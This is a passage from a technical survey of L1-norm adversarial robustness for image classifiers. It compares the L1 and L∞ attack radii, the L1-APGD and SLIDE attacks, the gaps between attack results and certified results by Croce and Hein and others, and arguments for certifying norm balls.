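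CURE's 29.3% and MMR-Universal's 35.4% on CIFAR-10 can't be used to rank the two methods either, because they were measured at different radii. CURE's L∞ radius is four times MMR-Universal's and its L2 radius is five times as large, but its L1 radius is half as large. The hull theorem also helps CURE less, because CURE's L1 and L∞ radii would imply an L2 radius of 0.177 for a linear margin, well short of the 0.5 it has to certify, whereas MMR-Universal's radii imply more than the 0.1 it needs.

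## What the L1 ball shows about the form of adversarial perturbations

An L1 attacker usually does best by changing a few pixel values a lot, and an L∞ attacker by changing all of them a little. Comparing the sizes of the smallest L1 and L∞ perturbations that change a prediction gives a rough idea of how many pixel values the prediction depends on.

### The ratio of the two radii

For a linear margin with weights w, the L1 radius is the margin divided by ‖w‖∞, and the L∞ radius is the margin divided by ‖w‖₁. Dividing the L1 radius by the L∞ radius cancels the margin:

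L1 radius / L∞ radius = ‖w‖₁ / ‖w‖∞

If k coordinates have equal weight and the others have zero weight, the ratio is k. It is 1 when only one coordinate has weight and d when all d coordinates have equal weight. The table gives three cases for a 784-pixel digit image with a margin of 0.5, ignoring the limits on pixel values.

| Weights | L1 radius | L∞ radius | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on one pixel, 0 on the rest | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
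| 0.01 on every pixel | 50 | 0.064 | 784 |
| 1 on one pixel, 0.01 on the other 783 | 0.5 | 0.057 | 8.8 |

In the mixed case, the L1 attacker changes only the important pixel. The L∞ attacker changes every pixel, and the 783 weak ones account for 89% of the fall in the margin.

A ratio of about 9 could also come from nine pixels of equal weight, so the two radii alone do not determine how the weights are distributed. The L2 radius can distinguish these cases, because the squared ratio of the L1 radius to the L2 radius is ‖w‖₂²/‖w‖∞², which is 1.08 in the mixed case and 9 for nine equal weights.

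### Why the reading is only local in a deep network

A ReLU network is linear only within each region of the input space. The gradient of the margin gives the weights of the linear function in the input's region, but an attacker may have to leave that region to change the prediction, and different attackers may end up in different regions.

The earlier margin 1 − x₁ + max(0, 0.5 − x₂) is a small example. At the starting point (0, 0), both inputs have equal weight, which suggests that the ratio of the L1 robust radius to the L∞ robust radius is 2. Once x₂ exceeds 0.5, only x₁ matters, which suggests a ratio of 1. The true radii are 1.5 in L1 and 1 in L∞, so the ratio is 1.5.

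The norm conversions given earlier put the ratio of the robust radii between 1 and d for any classifier. A ratio of 1 means that changing one input is enough to change the prediction, and that changing others as well would not allow a smaller change to each. It no longer means that only one input matters. For example, if all inputs start at 0 and the margin is 1 − max(x₁, …, x_d), which a ReLU network can compute, both radii are 1, but any of the d inputs can change the prediction alone.

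Certified radii can distort the ratio further. Let the margin be 10 − s, where s is the earlier sum of 784 ReLUs, each with its own input starting at 0. The robust radii are 10 in L1 and 0.013 in L∞, so the ratio is 784. Relaxing each ReLU separately certifies only 0.025 in L1 but the full 0.013 in L∞. The certified ratio is 2, as if the margin depended on only two inputs.

With smoothing, the ratio of the certified L1 radius to the certified L∞ radius may not depend on the network. For a CIFAR-10 image, the ratio is always 3,072 if the L∞ radius is converted from an L1 certificate, and always 55 if both radii are derived from a Gaussian L2 certificate.

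Attacks and certificates together can bound the true ratio of the L1 radius to the L∞ radius. Suppose the certified radii are 1 in L1 and 0.02 in L∞, and attacks succeed at 3 in L1 and 0.03 in L∞. The ratio is then at least 1/0.03 ≈ 33 and at most 3/0.02 = 150. This range is wide, but it is valid however loose the certificates are.

### Whether L1 and L∞ attacks find the same perturbations

While choosing budgets for their multi-norm training, Croce and Hein tested how often the two kinds of attack overlap. They attacked ordinarily trained networks on four data sets with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes a step that raises the classifier's loss and then moves the result back inside the budget. They then measured each perturbation in the other norms.

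| Data set | L1 budget | L∞ budget | L1 perturbations within the L∞ budget | L∞ perturbations within the L1 budget | L2 perturbations within the L∞ budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1 | 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| German traffic signs | 3 | 4/255 | 0% | 0% | 0.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 2/255 | 0% | 0% | 16% |

The L2 budgets were 0.3 for the two MNIST data sets, 0.2 for the traffic signs and 0.1 for CIFAR-10.

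The zeros for L∞ perturbations result largely from how the attack works. Each step moves every value up or down by the same amount, according to the sign of its gradient. On CIFAR-10, using the full L∞ budget on all 3,072 values gives an L1 norm of 24, twelve times the L1 budget.

The zeros for L1 perturbations are more informative because, by a geometric calculation, about 98% of the volume of the CIFAR-10 L1 ball lies inside the L∞ ball. But every perturbation the L1 attack found was in the other 2%, where at least one value changes by more than 2/255.

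Zero overlap also occurs for a linear classifier with a single flat boundary, so it does not show that the network has separate weaknesses. In the three-input example with weights 2, −3 and 6, the shortest L1 change was (0, 0, −0.70) and the shortest L∞ change was (−0.38, +0.38, −0.38). Each change exceeds the other's budget, although both exploit the same weights.

A better test is whether making a network robust in one norm also helps in the other. Croce and Hein's results differ between data sets. On traffic signs, Wong and Kolter's certified L∞ training gave a lower error than ordinary training under the L∞ attack (36.1% versus 71.1%) but a higher error under the L1 attack (87.8% versus 60.5%). On CIFAR-10, adversarial training against L∞ lowered both errors, from 88.6% to 52.5% under the L∞ attack and from 61.0% to 39.6% under the L1 attack. The two weaknesses therefore seem largely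 separate in the traffic-sign network and partly shared in the CIFAR-10 network.

### L1 attacks within the pixel range

Croce and Hein calculated that when pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, the worst L1 perturbation of a linear margin pushes several values to 0 or 1 instead of changing one by the whole budget. This limit can also change the ratio of the L1 radius to the L∞ radius. In the mixed case above, suppose the important pixel can move by only 0.2 in the harmful direction. The L1 attacker must then lower the margin by another 0.3 using pixels with a weight of 0.01, which takes 30 more units of budget. The L1 radius rises from 0.5 to 30.2. The L∞ radius stays at 0.057 because the L∞ attacker moves the important pixel by only that much, which is within the 0.2 limit. The ratio therefore rises from 8.8 to 533, although the weights are the same.

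Earlier versions of PGD projected an image onto the L1 ball and then clipped it to the pixel range, which wastes part of the budget. Suppose two pixels start at 0.5, the budget is 1, and a step raises the first by 3 and the second by 0.4. Projection onto the L1 ball gives changes of 1 and 0, and clipping reduces the first to 0.5, so half the budget is unused. The nearest point that satisfies both limits has changes of 0.5 and 0.4.

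Croce and Hein's attack, L1-APGD, uses this exact projection and also adapts its steps:

1. It spends 30% of its iterations in a ball of three times the permitted radius, 30% in one of twice the radius, and the rest in the permitted ball. The pixel range applies throughout.
2. Its first steps change a fifth of all values. Later steps change fewer, depending on how many values differ from the original in the best perturbation so far.

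They compared it with SLIDE, an earlier PGD attack by Tramèr and Boneh that changes 1% of the values in each step. The table shows the accuracy of four CIFAR-10 networks under attack at an L1 radius of 12, with 100 iterations on 1,000 images.

| Norm used in training | Clean accuracy | Under SLIDE | Under L1-APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 87.1% | 66.6% | 61.3% |
| L1, L2 and L∞ | 82.1% | 53.2% | 49.7% |
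| L2 | 91.5% | 35.1% | 30.2% |
| L∞ | 88.7% | 14.2% | 8.0% |

L1-APGD was stronger on eleven of the twelve networks tested, lowering accuracy by a further 1.4 to 11.7 percentage points. The exception was a network whose gradients give an attacker little useful information. L1-APGD reduced its accuracy to 41.4%, while a gradient-free attack reduced it to 20.2%.

These gains come from both the exact projection and the adaptive steps. When Croce and Hein changed only the projection in the older attacks, accuracy under attack fell slightly in most cases. Treating the pixel range correctly therefore explains only part of the gain over SLIDE.

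It also explains only part of the overestimates in earlier papers. One network had a published L1 accuracy of 59.6%, and Croce and Hein's full set of attacks reduced it to 7.6%. But SLIDE with ten restarts had already reduced it to 13.9%. For two networks trained against several norms, the accuracy fell from 54.0% to 46.8% and from 53.0% to 46.5%.

### How sparse the perturbations are

Training against SLIDE shows that the number of changed values matters even within one L1 ball. After about 4,000 training iterations, Croce and Hein's network still resisted SLIDE, but its accuracy under L1-APGD had dropped to nearly zero. They hypothesize that SLIDE's perturbations are all roughly equally sparse, so the network learns to resist only those. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) also attributes such failures in L1 training to overfitting to sparse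 perturbations.

Changing 5% of the values in each SLIDE step prevented the collapse, but the final accuracy under attack was only about 50%. Training with L1-APGD, which varies the number of changed values, reached 59.7% against several strong attacks.

The sparsity of a successful attack depends on the algorithm as well as the norm. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares two attacks, L1-APGD and AFW, running AFW with a p-norm at p = 1.01. L1-APGD gives sparser perturbations by the paper's first measure of sparsity, but less sparse ones on most models by a count of changed values. Adversarial training makes the perturbations from both attacks less sparse, which the paper presents as a sign that the training protects mainly against sparse changes.

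Such measurements describe only the perturbations that an algorithm found. If it found one that changes 300 values, a successful one that changes five may still exist.

### The gap between attack and certificate

In 2019, Croce and Hein attacked and certified the same networks at the same L1 radius. The table gives results on 1,000 test images per data set for the networks trained with MMR-Universal. The last two columns give the percentage of images that neither an attack nor a proof resolved.

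| Data set | L1 radius | Accuracy under L1 attack | Certified L1 accuracy | Unresolved, L1 | Unresolved, L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 93.6% | 79.2% | 14.4 | 0.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1 | 75.0% | 47.6% | 27.4 | 0.8 |
| German traffic signs | 3 | 50.3% | 48.5% | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 43.6% | 36.6% | 7.0 | 0.0 |

The L∞ gap is smaller because Croce and Hein used the exact mixed-integer program only for L∞, where preprocessing makes it fast enough. For L1 they relied on Wong and Kolter's looser linear bounds, so the difference between the last two columns is not evidence that L1 robustness is inherently harder to prove.

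The gap between the share of images on which the attack fails and the share the verifier certifies also depends on how the network was trained. On the MNIST network with ordinary training, the L1 attack failed on 97.7% of the images and the verifier certified none. Wong and Kolter's L2 training left only 4.0% of the Fashion-MNIST images unresolved in L1, but 97.6% of the MNIST images.

Part of the gap may come from weak attacks. The 2019 experiments used a version of PGD with steps of fixed sparsity and a second attack that searches for a minimal perturbation. L1-APGD, which did not exist yet, might have fooled the networks on some of the unresolved images. However, in the exact L1 searches that Carlini and colleagues completed on a small adversarially trained network, the attack came within about 6% of the minimal distance on average. Loose proofs are therefore more likely to be the main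 cause, at least for small networks.

A certificate that ignores the pixel range can widen the gap, because it leaves an image unresolved even if the only nearby adversarial examples have pixel values below 0 or above 1.

Smoothed classifiers have two further sources of error. The standard certificate uses only the class probabilities under noise, and the best attack on the base network may not be the best attack on the smoothed one. Delattre and colleagues examined both effects on CIFAR-10, using L2 perturbations and a network with a known Lipschitz constant. Including that constant in the smoothing bound brought the certified accuracy closer to the accuracy under attack, though they present this as an approximation, not a guarantee. They also warn that they probably slightly overestimate the accuracy under attack, because their attack did not target the smoothed classifier directly.

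### What a small L1 change looks like

L1-bounded perturbations usually leave most of an image unmodified, but they can also change nearly all of it. With a budget of 12, an attacker can change 3,060 of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values by 1/255 each. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein justify the L1 budget by arguing that L1 attacks leave most of the image unmodified, so the classifier's decision should not change. This argument covers only the typical attacks. *Sparse-PGD* (2024) notes that L1-bounded perturbations are usually but not necessarily sparse, and limits the number of changed pixels instead.

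An L1 certificate of radius t covers every change to t greyscale pixels. This follows from the convex hull that Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen describe. Covering t colour pixels requires a radius of 3t, so a radius of 12 covers any change to four of them. The certificate must also cover many changes that are not sparse, so L1 certification may fail on images that a few-pixel verifier could certify.

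L1 distance is also an unreliable measure of what people notice. Four white pixels on a black background have an L1 norm of 12 and are easy to see. Adding 2/255 to every value of a CIFAR-10 image changes it by an L1 distance of 24 but makes it less than 1% brighter.

An attacker can also use changes that look natural but have a large norm. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) introduces the Shadow Attack, which penalises rough and strongly coloured changes instead of limiting their norm. Against smoothed classifiers with Gaussian noise, even its more restricted version, which makes the same change to all colour channels, succeeded on 98.5% of the images on which the classifier did not abstain. The altered CIFAR-10 images had certified L2 radii of 0.22, compared with 0.14 for natural images. These certificates are correct, because each applies to a ball around the altered image, and the original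 lies outside that ball. A large certified radius therefore does not rule out tampering. The experiment used L2 certificates, but an L1 certificate also gives no guarantee about changes outside its ball.

### The case for certifying norm balls

Mangal and colleagues start from the objection that norm budgets treat attackers as both too weak, because real attackers need not keep to a norm, and too strong, because the budgets let them set every input value. They also concede that developers deploy vulnerable models anyway and rarely use certified defences.

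The main argument for studying norm-bounded changes is that robustness to them is a minimum requirement for security-critical uses, since a model that fails on tiny changes is unlikely to be safe against larger ones. The methods also apply to some other kinds of change, such as rotations, where a verifier can bound the angle instead of the pixel values.

They also argue that nobody can write down a general definition of "looks the same to a person" that a verifier could use. A second neural network could judge similarity, but an attacker could fool both networks at once. A norm ball is a crude substitute, but it is precise enough for a proof. They also cite evidence that robust models transfer better to new tasks and give more interpretable explanations. These arguments mostly address the objection that norm budgets are too weak. They give less support to the claim that attackers often control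 every input value, and they apply to norm balls in general rather than to L1 specifically.

Mangal and colleagues reply that, in principle, robustness need not reduce accuracy if inputs from different classes are at least 2ε apart. In that case, there is a perfectly accurate classifier that is robust at radius ε and whose Lipschitz constant gives the exact distance to the decision boundary. They acknowledge that such a classifier may still be hard to learn and may need a larger network.

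They consider Lipschitz-based training the most promising approach because it lets a system check each input in real time. Their evidence for its progress comes from L2, and the length-preserving layers used there have no direct L1 counterpart, so their recommendation is less well supported for L1. They also consider sampling too slow for checks during deployment, but that objection applies less to Levine and Feizi's deterministic L1 method, which is much faster.

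Mangal and colleagues prove that certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy against any attacker within the budget. The proof assumes that the correct label is constant throughout each ball, which becomes doubtful for large L1 radii. On a 28-by-28 digit image, a budget of 14 could paint a white line one pixel wide across half the image, which could turn a 1 into a 7. The same budget spread evenly over all 784 pixels would change each by only 0.018. A classifier with a valid certificate at that radius would have to label both altered images as 1.
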